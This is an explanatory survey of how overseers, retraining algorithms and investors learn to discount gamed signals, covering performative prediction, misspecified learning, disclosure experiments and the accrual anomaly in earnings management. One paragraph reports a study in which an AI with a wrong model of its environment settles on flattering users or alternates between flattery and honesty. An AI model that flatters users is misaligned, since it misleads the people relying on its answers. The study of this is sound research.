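Near the fixed point, a small increase in this round's weight lowers the next round's weight by 2(1 − b) times as much, where b is the fixed-point weight. Errors therefore shrink only if b is above 0.5, which requires m to be below 2. Because b is also the share of variation in quality that the signal explains at the fixed point, simple re-estimation works only for signals that would still explain more than half of that variation. When m is above 2, the overseer ends up alternating between two weights that add up to 1 and multiply to 1/m², unless it starts exactly at the fixed point.

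At m = 4, an overseer caught in the cycle would do far better to ignore the signal, which would give a mean squared error equal to the variance of quality. In the cycle, even if the overseer subtracted the right average every time, its error would be about 12 times that variance in the trusting rounds and 0.87 times in the others. At the fixed point, its error would be 0.66 times the variance.

Subtracting the right average would also be hard. The agents in the earlier example inflated their scores by 30 points on average at m = 2. At m = 4 they would add an average of 112 points in rounds when the overseer trusts the score and 8 in the others. An overseer who subtracts the inflation it saw last time would subtract 8 points when it should subtract 112, and would overrate the average agent by 97. Overseers in equilibrium are right on average even when gaming has ruined the signal, but an overseer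 who is still learning may not be.

A simple remedy is to move only part of the way toward each new estimate. If the overseer moves a fraction s of the way, errors near the fixed point shrink as long as s is below 2/(3 − 2b). Any s of two thirds or less satisfies this for every m. The last column of the table shows an overseer who moves halfway each time and reaches the fixed point within a few rounds. But smaller steps also make the overseer slower to respond when agents discover a new way to game the signal.

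### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same process for a much wider range of statistical models. A prediction is *performative* if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Gaming is a special case, since borrowers may change their applications to suit the bank's model. A model is *stable*, or a fixed point of retraining, if refitting it to the data that result from its use gives the same model again.

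Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the model's expected error curves upward around the best fit, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change. The condition roughly requires agents to react weakly to a change in the rule, relative to how sharply error rises away from the best rule. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten retrainings cut the distance at least a thousandfold.

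Retraining can still converge when the condition fails, but Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which it never does, including some where the agents react only slightly but γ is zero. In one of their examples, a forecaster predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise, so a forecaster who copies the last outcome will predict 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. Unlike the linear model, this example has no stable forecast.

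*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the same condition for plain retraining. But an overseer can keep its old data, and *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. The linear model shows why this can help. Suppose the overseer fits each new weight to the last two rounds together, comparing each score with the average for its own round. One of those rounds had heavy gaming and the other had little, so using both keeps the overseer from overreacting to either. Small errors then die out for any m, though slowly when m is large.

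These results assume that agents always respond to a given rule in the same way. If agents learn better tricks while the rule stays the same, the stable point moves and the overseer may never reach it. The theorems therefore cover an overseer learning about a fixed form of gaming, but do not show what happens when each correction leads agents to invent a new form.

### Learning by experiment

A stable rule is not always the best one. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable and best rules are close together when agents react weakly and γ is large. In the linear model with m = 1, Frankel and Kartik calculate that the best weight is 0.59, somewhat below the fixed point of 0.68. But if an overseer used 0.59 and re-estimated the weight from the resulting data, it would get about 0.74, and if it trusted that estimate, it would abandon the better rule.

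To find the better weight, the overseer has to compare rules instead of refitting one. It can try a weight, let agents adapt, measure its errors against ground truth, and then try a slightly different weight. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues proved in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that a version of this procedure leads to the overseer's best rule. The proof requires the overseer's error after agents respond to be a bowl-shaped function of the rule, as it is in the linear model. The overseer must also change its rule more slowly than the agents adapt, or it will measure their response to an earlier rule.

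If the overseer adapts much faster than the agents, the roles are reversed, and the agents in effect move first. Zrnic and colleagues give the example of an email provider that retrains its spam filter every couple of hours, while spammers change their messages once a week. A spammer gains little from a message that beats only the current filter, and does better to choose the one that will get the most clicks after the filter has adjusted. Drivers on ride-sharing platforms have done something similar, logging off together to make the pricing algorithm raise fares and then logging back on.

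Zrnic and colleagues found that both the overseer and the agents can gain from this reversal. In one of their examples, agents can move their signal by up to 2 units and the overseer fits a straight line. With the other quantities set to 1, having the agents move first instead of the overseer lowers the overseer's avoidable error from 0.40 to 0.25 and raises the agents' reward from 0.40 to 0.50. Agents who expect the overseer to refit its rule stop at 1 unit of gaming, because any more would reduce the overseer's trust in the signal enough to leave the agents worse off.

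This example is weaker evidence about discounting than it seems. Every agent shifts its signal by the same amount, but the overseer's formula has no constant term, so the overseer cannot subtract the shift. If it could, it would recover the truth whichever side moved first. Zrnic and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the bad agents game, using a formula that also had no constant term. Both sides again did better when agents moved first, provided that agents could game a lot and good agents were not a large majority.

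The reversal also happens only if the agents act together or are few and large. Zrnic and colleagues treat all the agents as a single player. One spammer among thousands has almost no effect on how the filter changes, so they have no reason to hold back for the sake of the others. The drivers could move the price only because they coordinated.

Agents may also study the overseer. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) considers a sender who faces the same receiver repeatedly and doesn't know how strongly the receiver reacts to evidence. A merchant who gets a fraud warning, for example, may treat it as near proof or barely change their mind. The sender must work out the strength of the reaction from the receiver's actions alone, while still trying to persuade. This sender chooses what information to provide rather than inflating a score, but an agent could learn an overseer's discount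 in much the same way.

### Learning with a wrong model

So far the overseer has learned every agent's true quality and has only had to fit the data. An overseer with less ground truth must rely on its beliefs about where scores come from, and those beliefs may exclude the correct explanation from the start. Suppose agents have an average quality of 60 and an average score of 90. They add 10 points in a way the overseer knows about and 20 in a way it has never considered. The overseer subtracts 10 and concludes that average quality is 80. Every later batch of scores averages 90, as the overseer expects, so it grows more confident in the wrong estimate.

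Economists call this *misspecified* learning. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) describes it as learning from data while excluding the process that generated the data from the explanations considered. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) developed a general way to work out where such learning ends. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, each player does what seems best for it, and its beliefs don't have to be correct, only to fit the data better than the other possibilities it is willing to consider. They proved that if such players settle into steady behavior, that behavior is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. More data doesn't correct their beliefs, because they already hold the best of the explanations they allow.

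One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticizes a student's performance and then watches the student perform again. Suppose the two performances are independent and the instructor's comments have no effect. Students who did worse than average the first time will still improve by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, because their first result was unusually bad. Students who did better than average will decline by the same amount. An instructor who overlooks this will conclude that criticism works and praise backfires, and will start criticizing some good performances too, and the results will keep supporting the mistake. An overseer who cracks down after an unusually bad round of gaming could make the same mistake by crediting the crackdown with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

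In another example, a government believes inflation lowers unemployment, when only *unexpected* inflation does. Suppose unemployment is normally 6%, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point. Random shocks sometimes push inflation above what the public expects, and unemployment then falls, so the data seem to support the government's belief. If the government dislikes inflation and unemployment equally, in the way Esponda and Pouzo assume, it will aim for 3% inflation and believe that unemployment would be 7.5% without it. The public expects the 3%, so unemployment averages 6%, as it would with no inflation.

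The government goes wrong because it never sees what would happen under a different policy that the public had come to expect. An overseer who keeps refitting its weight has the same problem. It assumes that the gaming in its data is independent of its weight, although the weight helps cause it. At the fixed point the data fit this assumption, and only an experiment with a different weight would reveal that agents game less when the overseer relies less on the score.

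Occasional checks against ground truth can correct a wrong belief, but an overseer who is certain of one belief may respond to the evidence by changing another. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025) analyzes this problem in a version of Holmström's career model. An evaluator, such as a school, can pay for more careful assessment, which makes results a better guide to ability and so gives agents more reason to work hard. The evaluator and the market are certain of a mistaken belief about the average ability of a group of agents, and they learn only about how much effort contributes to results.

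An evaluator who underestimates agents' ability is surprised by good results and attributes them to effort. The evaluator then assesses more intensively, which limits the error. An evaluator who overestimates ability is disappointed by the results and concludes that effort achieves little. The evaluator then assesses less, so agents work less, and the evaluator has to lower the estimate of what effort achieves even further to explain the same disappointment. Echenique and Li show that in this case a small error about ability can lead to a large and stable error about effort.

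A numerical version shows how sudden the change can be. Let effort add h × q to the average result, where h is the intensity of assessment and q is the productivity of effort. The true q is 1, and an evaluator who believes in a given q finds it best to set h = q/2. If the evaluator overestimates average ability by some amount, the belief that best fits the results is

new q = 1 − overestimate / h

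Suppose the evaluator's belief starts at the true value of 1. With an overestimate of 0.10, the belief falls to 0.80, 0.75 and 0.73, and settles at 0.72. With an overestimate of 0.15, it falls to 0.70, 0.57, 0.48, 0.37 and 0.19, and then to the lowest value the evaluator considers possible. The threshold between these two outcomes is an overestimate of 0.125.

Echenique and Li's evaluator values effort and wants to encourage it. An overseer facing pure gaming would not want to encourage the gaming, so it might avoid this particular spiral. But it would still have to divide the average score between quality and gaming, and if it overestimated one by 10 points, it would have to underestimate the other by 10 to match the data.

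Learning with a wrong model can also never settle. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies Berk-Nash equilibrium to an AI that learns whether to give users honest answers or flattering ones. Here the AI has the wrong model of its environment, and the overseer's beliefs play no part. Depending on the rewards, the AI may settle on honesty, settle on flattery, or be able to settle on either. With some rewards it keeps switching, because each kind of answer produces data that make the other look better. If the AI had a correct model, one kind of answer would always be a stable choice, except when the rewards were tied.

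### What people learn in the laboratory

The overseers in these models calculate perfectly, even when their assumptions are wrong, but real people may not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested how well people interpret a missing signal. A sender had private information and could disclose it or stay silent, and a receiver then had to act on the disclosure or the silence.

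In theory, silence shouldn't help senders for long. Suppose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and senders want receivers to guess high. If receivers assume silent senders are average and guess 3, senders with a 4 or 5 will disclose it. The silent senders then average only 2, so once receivers learn this, senders with a 3 will disclose too. The remaining silent senders average 1.5, so once receivers adjust again, senders with a 2 will also disclose, and only those with a 1 will stay silent. In this example, repeated re-estimation leads receivers to the truth because each correction leaves fewer senders with a reason to hide.

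The participants did not reach that outcome. Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information, and how much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react. Those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence. Their actions were closely related to their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than failing to act on what they knew.

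So the senders understood the receivers better than the receivers understood them, even though the game was simple and the receivers could have worked out the senders' motives. Feedback seems to matter, but the receivers also had an easier task than most overseers do. All the senders wanted the same thing and could hide information only by staying silent, whereas an overseer looking at an inflated score doesn't know how much of it to believe.

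The laboratory labor market described earlier was closer to ordinary gaming. There too, the participants' mistakes took time to shrink, and the firms tended to pay slightly too much for the managers they hired. The firms' estimates were right on average, but when several firms bid for the same manager, the one with the most optimistic estimate usually wins and can overpay. To avoid this, a firm has to bid below its own estimate, on top of any discount for gaming.

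## Do investors correct for managed earnings?

Stock prices respond to signs of managed earnings, but researchers disagree about whether they respond quickly and strongly enough, partly because nobody can directly observe how much of a reported profit comes from earnings management.

### How accruals move profit between years

Suppose a company earns 100 every year and collects all of it in cash before the year ends. In December of year 1, the manager books a sale that belongs in January. The sale brings a profit of 10, and the customer still pays in January.

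| | Year 1, honest | Year 1, sale booked early | Year 2, honest | Year 2, after early booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash earned | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accruals | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Reported profit | 100 | 110 | 100 | 90 |

*Accruals* are the part of reported profit that is not cash received or paid in the period. Early booking raises them by 10 in year 1 and lowers them by 10 in year 2, so total profit over the two years is 200 either way. To report 110 again in year 2, the manager has to bring forward 20 of profit from year 3.

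Most accruals are honest. A company that ships goods in December and collects the money in January has earned the profit in December, and a fast-growing company will have many such unpaid sales. Researchers therefore try to separate normal accruals, which the state of the business explains, from *discretionary* accruals, which may reflect the manager's choices. Balsam, Bartov and Marquardt (2000), in *Accruals Management, Investor Sophistication, and Equity Valuation*, use a standard method called the Jones model. It fits this formula to companies in the same industry and quarter:

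accruals / A = α₁ × (1 / A) + α₂ × (change in sales / A) + α₃ × (plant and equipment / A) + residual

A is the company's total assets at the end of the previous quarter. The formula includes sales growth because growth usually leaves more customers' bills unpaid, and plant and equipment because they wear out, which lowers profit without any cash leaving the company. The residual is the estimate of discretionary accruals. If the formula predicts accruals of 2% of assets and the company has 5%, the estimate is 3%.

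This estimate can miss gaming. Booking a sale early also raises reported sales, so the formula treats part of the inflation as normal. The formula also compares each company with its industry, so it cannot detect inflation shared by every company in that industry.

The model can also indicate gaming where there is none. Balsam and colleagues cite work by Jeter and Shivakumar showing that it assigns positive discretionary accruals to companies with below-median cash flow even when they have not managed their earnings. To reduce this bias, Balsam and colleagues subtract each company's figure for the same quarter a year earlier.

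A discretionary accrual may not be gaming even when it is measured correctly, since managers can use their discretion to make profit a better guide to the business. Balsam and colleagues note that a 1996 study by Subramanyam found that companies with higher discretionary accruals were worth more on average. *What does the market know?* (Luneva, 2022) describes a more recent estimate by Nikolaev in which real economic performance explains most of the variation in accruals. An investor who deducted every unusual accrual from profit would undervalue many honest companies.

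### Are investors misled when companies sell stock?

Managers have a clear reason to inflate profits just before their company sells new stock, because a higher share price raises more money. Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998), in *Earnings management and the underperformance of seasoned equity offerings*, studied already-listed companies that were selling more stock. Those with high discretionary accruals before the offering had lower profits afterwards and lower *abnormal* returns (returns relative to a benchmark such as similar companies).

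In the working paper, Welch, Teoh and Wong reported that the most aggressive quarter of issuers had an abnormal return of −48% over four years. They argued that investors naively extrapolated the rise in profits without fully adjusting for accounting choices they could have seen. Rangan (1998), in *Earnings management and the performance of seasoned equity offerings*, also found that earnings management around an offering predicts later changes in profit and market-adjusted returns. Teoh, Welch and Wong found a similar pattern among companies selling stock to the public for the first time. In *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, they reported that the most aggressive quarter of these companies returned about 20% less over three years than the most conservative quarter.

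Shivakumar (2000), in *Do firms mislead investors by overstating earnings before seasoned equity offerings?*, agrees that companies inflate their profits before offerings but disputes that this misleads investors. Shivakumar finds that when a company announces an offering, investors infer the inflation and undo its effect on the share price. Shivakumar attributes the opposite conclusion to badly specified tests. This is close to Stein's model, in which a company that reported honestly would suffer because investors would discount its reported profits anyway.

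Suppose a stock is worth 100, but inflated profits have pushed its price to 110. Leaving aside everything else that moves prices, the two accounts predict:

| | Investors are misled | Investors expect inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Price before the company announces the offering | 110 | 110 |
| Price after the announcement | 110 | 100 |
| Price after profits fall back | 100 | 100 |

Profits fall after the offering in both cases, so falling profits don't show which is right. Neither does a price drop at the announcement, because investors may take any sale of stock as a sign that managers think the price is too high. It is more useful to compare issuers with high and low discretionary accruals. If investors correct fully, the stocks of issuers with high accruals should fall more at the announcement and do no worse afterwards. Investors might also correct for part of the inflation in earnings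 at the announcement and discover the rest later, in which case both sides would be partly right.

Returns after a stock offering are difficult to measure because the result depends on the benchmark. In *Is the Abnormal Return Following Equity Issuances Anomalous?*, Brav, Geczy and Gompers (1998) found that a benchmark with four common influences on stock returns could account for the returns after seasoned offerings from 1975 to 1992. Lyandres, Sun and Zhang (2005) point out that issuers invest more than otherwise similar companies, and that companies that invest heavily tend to have lower returns. Adjusting for investment reduced issuers' apparent underperformance by 37–46%, and the remainder was largely insignificant.

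These criticisms concern issuers in general, whereas Teoh and colleagues compare issuers with one another. A better benchmark would explain their result only if aggressive issuers also differ from the others in some relevant way, such as by investing more. They may well invest more, since growing companies tend to have large accruals. But the benchmark would have to be wrong by roughly 1.4 percentage points every month to produce a 48% loss over four years. Lyandres and colleagues measured an average return gap of only 0.37 points a month between low- and high-investment companies, so investment alone probably cannot explain a loss that large.

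The dispute may also have focused on the wrong kind of gaming. Kothari, Mizik and Roychowdhury's *Managing for the Moment* (2016) found that poor returns after offerings are most consistently linked to cuts in research, selling and administrative spending. These cuts resemble the hidden borrowing in Stein's model. Investors may be better at correcting for accruals, because accruals leave a gap between profit and cash that a careful investor can notice.

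If Teoh and colleagues are right, gaming before offerings is harmful in all three senses. Investors overpay for issuers on average and overrate the most aggressive ones in particular, and the issuers profit from it. If Shivakumar is right, investors price issuers correctly on average, and they may keep the signal informative by discounting the issuers that game most. But an issuer that stopped gaming would still be worse off than one that continued.

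### How quickly do prices correct?

American companies usually announce their quarterly profit a few weeks before they file full accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Until the filing, most investors lack the figures they need to estimate accruals. Balsam and colleagues used this delay to study when prices respond to managed earnings and whether professional investors correct for them sooner.

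Balsam and colleagues chose 613 quarterly reports from 366 companies between 1996 and 1998 that looked suspicious. In each, profit per share matched analysts' consensus forecast or beat it by one cent, and discretionary accruals changed by at least 1% of assets from a year earlier. The filing came an average of 23 days after the earnings announcement. They counted a company's investors as sophisticated if institutions held more than 40% of its stock.

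The table shows how returns changed, in percentage points, for each additional 1% of assets in unexpected discretionary accruals.

| Period | Institutions hold 40% or less | Institutions hold more than 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Around the profit announcement | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Between the announcement and the filing | No clear effect | −0.07 |
| 17 trading days around the filing | −0.24 | No clear effect |
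| Next 17 trading days | No clear effect | No clear effect |

In companies with few institutional owners, prices corrected when the full accounts came out. An investor who bought the quarter of these stocks with the lowest unexpected accruals and bet against the quarter with the highest would have gained 6.65% over the 17 days around the filing. (Investors may not have been able to make this trade, because they would have needed the accruals before the filing.) In companies with more institutional owners, the same trade would have gained only 0.12%. Balsam and colleagues suggest that institutions had already worked out how earnings were inflated from other sources, such as conference calls and private conversations with managers.

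The evidence for this early correction is weak. The −0.07 is only marginally significant and less than a third the size of the later correction in the other group. Large accruals in companies with many institutional owners may also have reflected real business more often, so investors would have had less to correct. Balsam and colleagues cite research in which companies with more institutional owners had lower discretionary accruals.

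The main result also depends on the time window and the measure of discretionary accruals. They found no effect in the three or seven days around the filing, which they take to mean that ordinary investors need longer to correct for the inflated earnings. The effect was much weaker when they used the level of discretionary accruals instead of the change from a year earlier.

If the result holds, investors overvalue inflated profits at first but correct their mistake within weeks, which makes the signal more informative than it was at the announcement. But the correction may have been too small. The lack of further movement over the next 17 days shows only that investors had stopped correcting by then. The losses that Teoh and colleagues found built up over years, so investors could have made a quick partial correction and still been too optimistic.

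### What happened when investors learned more about managers' pay?

Fischer and Verrecchia's model predicts that investors will put more weight on reported profits when they know more about managers' motives. Ferri, Zheng and Zou (2017) tested this in *Uncertainty in Managers’ Reporting Objectives and Investors’ Response to Earnings Reports*, using rules that the SEC introduced in 2006. These required companies to disclose much more about executives' pay, including their performance targets and when their stock awards would vest. Investors could then see more clearly what a manager stood to gain from reporting a given profit.

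The rules applied to financial years ending on or after December 15, 2006. Companies whose years end in December had to comply almost immediately, while those whose years end in September, October or November had most of another year to prepare. Ferri and colleagues compared the two groups before and after the December companies began to comply, using 14,509 quarterly reports from 2,765 companies. Only 12% of the reports came from the companies that complied later, so the researchers reweighted that group to match the December companies on characteristics such as size, debt and industry.

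They measured the weight on profit with the *earnings response coefficient*, which compares a stock's return over the three days around an announcement with the size of the profit surprise. The surprise is actual profit per share minus analysts' forecast, divided by the stock price. For the December companies, the coefficient was initially 4.57, so a surprise worth 0.1% of the stock price moved the price by about 0.46%.

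After the rules took effect, the coefficient rose by 0.925 for the December companies relative to the others, or about 20% of its initial level. Without the reweighting, the rise was 0.648 and only marginally significant. But hardly any of the relative rise came from the companies that made the disclosures:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December companies | 4.57 | 4.67 | +0.10 |
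| Comparison companies | 5.74 | 4.92 | −0.82 |

The result therefore depends on the assumption that investors' response to the December companies would also have fallen without the new rules. The two groups had moved similarly in earlier years, which supports this assumption. The coefficient also rose more at companies whose disclosures the SEC did not criticize, and at those that revealed their finance chief's pay for the first time, although there were few of these. Ferri and colleagues found no effect at loss-making companies. They suggest that these companies tie pay less closely to financial targets, so investors learn less from pay disclosures about why a manager might inflate profits.

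Investors also respond when they learn that a particular company has gamed its earnings. Ferri and colleagues cite one study in which the coefficient fell by about 18% after companies restated their past accounts, and another in which it fell by more than half after material restatements. Investors had evidently trusted those accounts too much. They could still have been right on average if they knew that some companies were misreporting but not which ones. Many investors may never find out which ones. Luneva describes an estimate by Zakolyukina that 60% of chief executives misstate earnings at least once and run little risk of detection.

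The pay-disclosure test mainly concerns whether reported profits are still informative. Investors' stronger response to those profits suggests that they found them a better guide to value once they knew more about managers' incentives. It does not show that managers gained less from gaming, and in theory a stronger response lets them gain more. Luneva estimates that the 2006 rules increased what the market knew about misreporting incentives by 13%. In her model, each 1% increase in that knowledge makes prices 0.07% more accurate but reported profits 0.16% less accurate. If these effects scale proportionally, the rules made prices about 1% more accurate and reported profits about 2% less accurate.

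### How much noise is left in reported profits?

Outsiders cannot see a company's true profit, so some researchers estimate the remaining distortion indirectly, using what economists call *structural estimation*. They assume a model of how managers report profits and how investors respond, then find the parameter values that best reproduce actual reports and stock prices.

Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic (2019), in *Earnings Management and Earnings Quality*, applied it to American companies from 1990 to 2016. Managers in their model want a high stock price, but misreporting becomes more costly as past exaggerations build up in the accounts. These costs also vary in ways investors can't see, which makes reports noisy. Beyer and colleagues estimate that the variance of this noise averages 45% of the variance of shocks to companies' true earnings.

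As a result, when reported profit rises by $1, investors raise their estimate of true profit by only about 60 cents. For a single report with that much noise, the right figure would be 1/1.45, or about 69 cents. The actual figure is lower because investors also don't know how much of the company's past reported profit was real, so some of this year's profit may only reverse an earlier distortion.

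The noise matters less for a company's value than for its profit in a given year. Beyer and colleagues estimate that about 60% of a shock to true earnings carries over into the next year, 60% of that into the year after, and so on. An extra dollar of true profit adds about $2.50 to total profit over time, while a dollar of noise adds nothing. When they count the full effect of each shock over time, the variance of the noise is only about 5% of the variance of the shocks. An analyst who ignored misreporting would estimate that only about 30% of a shock carries over, mistaking the reversal of distortions for instability in the business.

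Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues took a different approach in *How uncertain is the market about managers' reporting objectives?*, using data from 2003 onward that included restatements, which reveal some past misreporting. They estimated their model twice, first assuming that true earnings follow a normal distribution and then letting the data determine the distribution. The average estimated inflation of earnings was about a quarter of a percent of assets in the first version and close to zero in the second. They conclude that earnings management is less common than accounting research suggests. The accounting scholar Ray Ball had raised the same doubt in 2013, asking why researchers with reliable evidence of manipulation so rarely report it to the people affected.

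Even so, they found that uncertainty about managers' motives causes a substantial loss of information. By their figures, unexpected changes in true profit are only about 0.6% of assets, so a small distortion can hide much of what investors want to learn.

Luneva estimated a similar model for 7,410 American companies from 1992 to 2020. To compare her estimates with the others, we can express the typical distortion as a share of the typical variation in true earnings. For Beyer and colleagues, this share is about 0.67 (the square root of 0.45). The comparison is approximate because each study defines that variation differently.

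| Study | Typical distortion as a share of the variation in true earnings |
|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 67% |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, normal distribution | 86% |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, distribution taken from the data | 40% |
| Luneva | 74% |

The estimates are fairly close, but they are less independent than they look, because all the models assume that investors set prices rationally. For the same reason, the models cannot be used to test whether investors are right on average, which Teoh and colleagues dispute. The results also depend on details of the models. When Bertomeu and colleagues tried a simpler version in which prices respond linearly to profits, they found almost no uncertainty about managers' motives. Finally, some of the noise that Beyer and colleagues measured comes from accounting rules that prevent even an honest manager from fully describing the business,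 rather than from gaming.

If the estimates are roughly right, a very small deduction can make investors nearly right on average, but they still lose a lot of information about individual companies. Managers also still benefit from gaming earnings. Bertomeu and colleagues estimate that what they gain from investors' uncertainty equals 40% or 85% of the usual variation in managers' payoffs, depending on the version of the model.

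In Luneva's model, investors benefit much more from independent information about a company's performance than from information about its manager's incentive to misreport. Before a company reports, investors already know roughly 77% of what the report will reveal about performance, but only 37% of what it will reveal about the incentive. A 1% increase in what they know about performance makes prices 1.25% more accurate, nearly 19 times the effect of a 1% increase in what they know about the incentive. It also makes reports 0.89% more accurate, because investors who know more from other sources rely less on the report, which gives managers less reason to inflate it.

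## How did investors and firms adapt to each other over time?

For decades, investors overpaid for American companies whose profits relied heavily on accruals, even though those profits predictably fell back. Most of that error disappeared around 2002. Two other signs of earnings management faded at about the same time: the extra return for just meeting analysts' forecasts, and the unusually large number of companies reporting tiny profits. But the same few years brought accounting scandals, a strict new law and a rush of hedge fund money, so investors' learning may not explain all of the change. Companies also turned to ways of managing earnings that are harder to see in the accounts.

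### The accrual anomaly

Sloan (1996), in *Do Stock Prices Fully Reflect Information in Accruals and Cash Flows*, sorted companies into ten groups each year from 1962 to 1991 by their accruals relative to their assets. Over the next year, stocks in the lowest group beat stocks of similar-sized companies by 4.9%, while those in the highest group lagged by 5.5%. An investor who bought the lowest group and bet against the highest would have gained 10.4% in the first year and another 4.8% in the second. The first-year return was positive in 28 of the 30 years. Researchers call this pattern the *accrual anomaly*.

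Sloan traced it to a mistake about how long profits last. On average, 86 cents of each extra dollar of cash profit carried over into the next year, compared with 77 cents of each dollar of accruals. Stock prices implied 83 cents for cash and 91 cents for accruals. When Sloan used companies' rankings instead of the raw figures to limit the influence of extreme cases, investors seemed to know that accruals were less reliable, but prices reflected only about a quarter of the difference.

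Investors could have corrected this mistake much sooner, because they could see from each year's results what had become of the previous year's accruals. Sloan cites a 1962 textbook that recommended adjusting profits for accruals, and several analysts were selling advice based on the same idea. The mistake still lasted at least three decades.

Most accruals are honest, so not all of the mispricing involved gaming. However, *The Role of Analysts’ Cash Flow Forecasts* (Mohanram, 2011) cites a study by Xie which found that investors mainly misprice the discretionary part of accruals. *Industry-Specific Discretionary Accruals and Earnings Management* (Ikram, 2011) divides that part into company-specific and industry-wide accruals. Companies with the highest company-specific discretionary accruals went on to trail a standard benchmark by about 4.8% a year, whereas industry-wide ones predicted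 no loss. Investors mispriced the company-specific accruals mainly when industry-wide accruals were also high. Ikram suggests that it then takes more work to tell manipulation from real business conditions.

### How the anomaly shrank

*Does Market Learning Explain the Disappearance of the Accrual Anomaly?* (Keskek, 2011) followed the strategy from 1988 to 2008 and found it stopped working in 2002. *What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) provides more recent figures for about 200 published trading strategies, 18 of which use accruals or other accounting data and can be tested on larger companies. The returns in the table are not directly comparable because the studies define accruals differently and choose different companies.

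| Study | Companies and strategy | Period | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan | Lowest tenth against highest tenth | 1962–1991 | 10.4% a year |
| Keskek | The same, profitable companies only | 1988–2001 | 18.9% a year |
| Keskek | The same, profitable companies only | 2002–2008 | 0.6% a year |
| Mohanram | Lowest fifth against highest fifth, broader measure of accruals | 1993–2001 | about 21% a year |
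| Mohanram | The same | 2002–2009 | 6.2% a year |
| Chen and Welch | Median of 18 accounting strategies, larger companies | From 2006 | 0.06% a month |

(Mohanram's figure for 1993–2001 is calculated from the averages for the whole period and for the later years.)

The anomaly therefore survived for about six years after Sloan published it. Some researchers expected it to last much longer. Mohanram quotes a 2006 paper by Lev and Nissim, which concluded that the anomaly "persists and will probably endure" because companies with extreme accruals were too small and risky for most institutions to buy.

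### Did investors learn?

Keskek tested three explanations for the change in 2002. Accruals might have become as lasting as cash profits, perhaps because companies had become more honest. Investors might have lost faith in earnings altogether after the scandals, so mistakes about earnings no longer moved prices. Or investors might have learned to give accruals the right weight.

The evidence favored the view that investors had learned. After 2002, accruals still didn't last as long as cash profits, so an investor who treated the two alike would have kept making the old mistake. Stock prices responded to other earnings surprises about as strongly as before. But the weights investors seemed to put on cash and accruals no longer differed significantly from the correct ones. With only seven years of data, Keskek could have missed a small remaining error.

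The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the main rival explanation. Congress passed it in July 2002, after the collapse of Enron and the discovery of accounting fraud at WorldCom. It made chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts, and it created a regulator for auditors. Companies did report less extreme accruals afterwards. In Keskek's data, the average for the highest group fell from 18.6% of assets to 13.7%. But if investors had kept making the same mistake about each dollar of accruals, this drop would have reduced their losses on these stocks by only about a quarter.

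A change in accounting rules in 2003 could also have helped. Until then, companies could book many restructuring costs before incurring them, which let managers move expenses between years. Mohanram's results hold when companies with restructuring charges are excluded, so the rule change is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Did hedge funds do the learning?

*Going, Going, Gone?* (Green, Hand and Soliman, 2011) attributes part of the decline to hedge funds, which can bet against overpriced stocks as well as buy underpriced ones. The strategy's returns fell as the funds managed more money and trading in companies with extreme accruals increased. The paper found weaker evidence that accruals themselves had become less misleading. Mohanram objects that trading also increased in companies without extreme accruals.

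Keskek's comparison of companies by ownership separates the effect of professional investors from that of the new law. Before 1996, the strategy worked about equally well whether or not institutions owned a company's stock. Between 1996 and 2001, its returns were lower for companies with moderate institutional ownership than for those with none, and were no longer statistically significant for companies with high institutional ownership. Sarbanes-Oxley had not yet been passed, so it cannot explain these differences. The timing is consistent with investors having read Sloan's paper, or discovered the same thing themselves, and traded on it where they could.

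Mohanram proposes that investors also learned from analysts' cash flow forecasts. Combined with the profit forecasts that analysts had long made, these imply a forecast of accruals. The share of companies with a cash flow forecast rose from 6% in 2001 to 25% in 2002 and 42% by 2009. Prices reflected accruals better once a company had such a forecast, and worse again if analysts stopped making it. But returns to the accrual strategy also fell among companies without cash flow forecasts, and Keskek found that the anomaly ended at the same time for companies that no analysts followed. Cash flow forecasts can therefore be only part of the explanation.

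Chen and Welch's study provides something like a control group, because many of the strategies it covers have nothing to do with managed earnings. Across all stocks, the typical published strategy earned 0.48% a month up to 2005 and 0.19% afterwards. Among larger companies, the return fell from 0.26% to 0.07%. Momentum strategies, for example, buy stocks that have recently risen. After 2005, their median return in larger companies was 0.05% a month, almost the same as for the accounting strategies. Chen and Welch point to publication, from which investors learn what to trade on, and to cheaper and faster trading. If strategies of every kind declined together, much of the accrual anomaly's decline probably did not depend on any special insight into accounting games.

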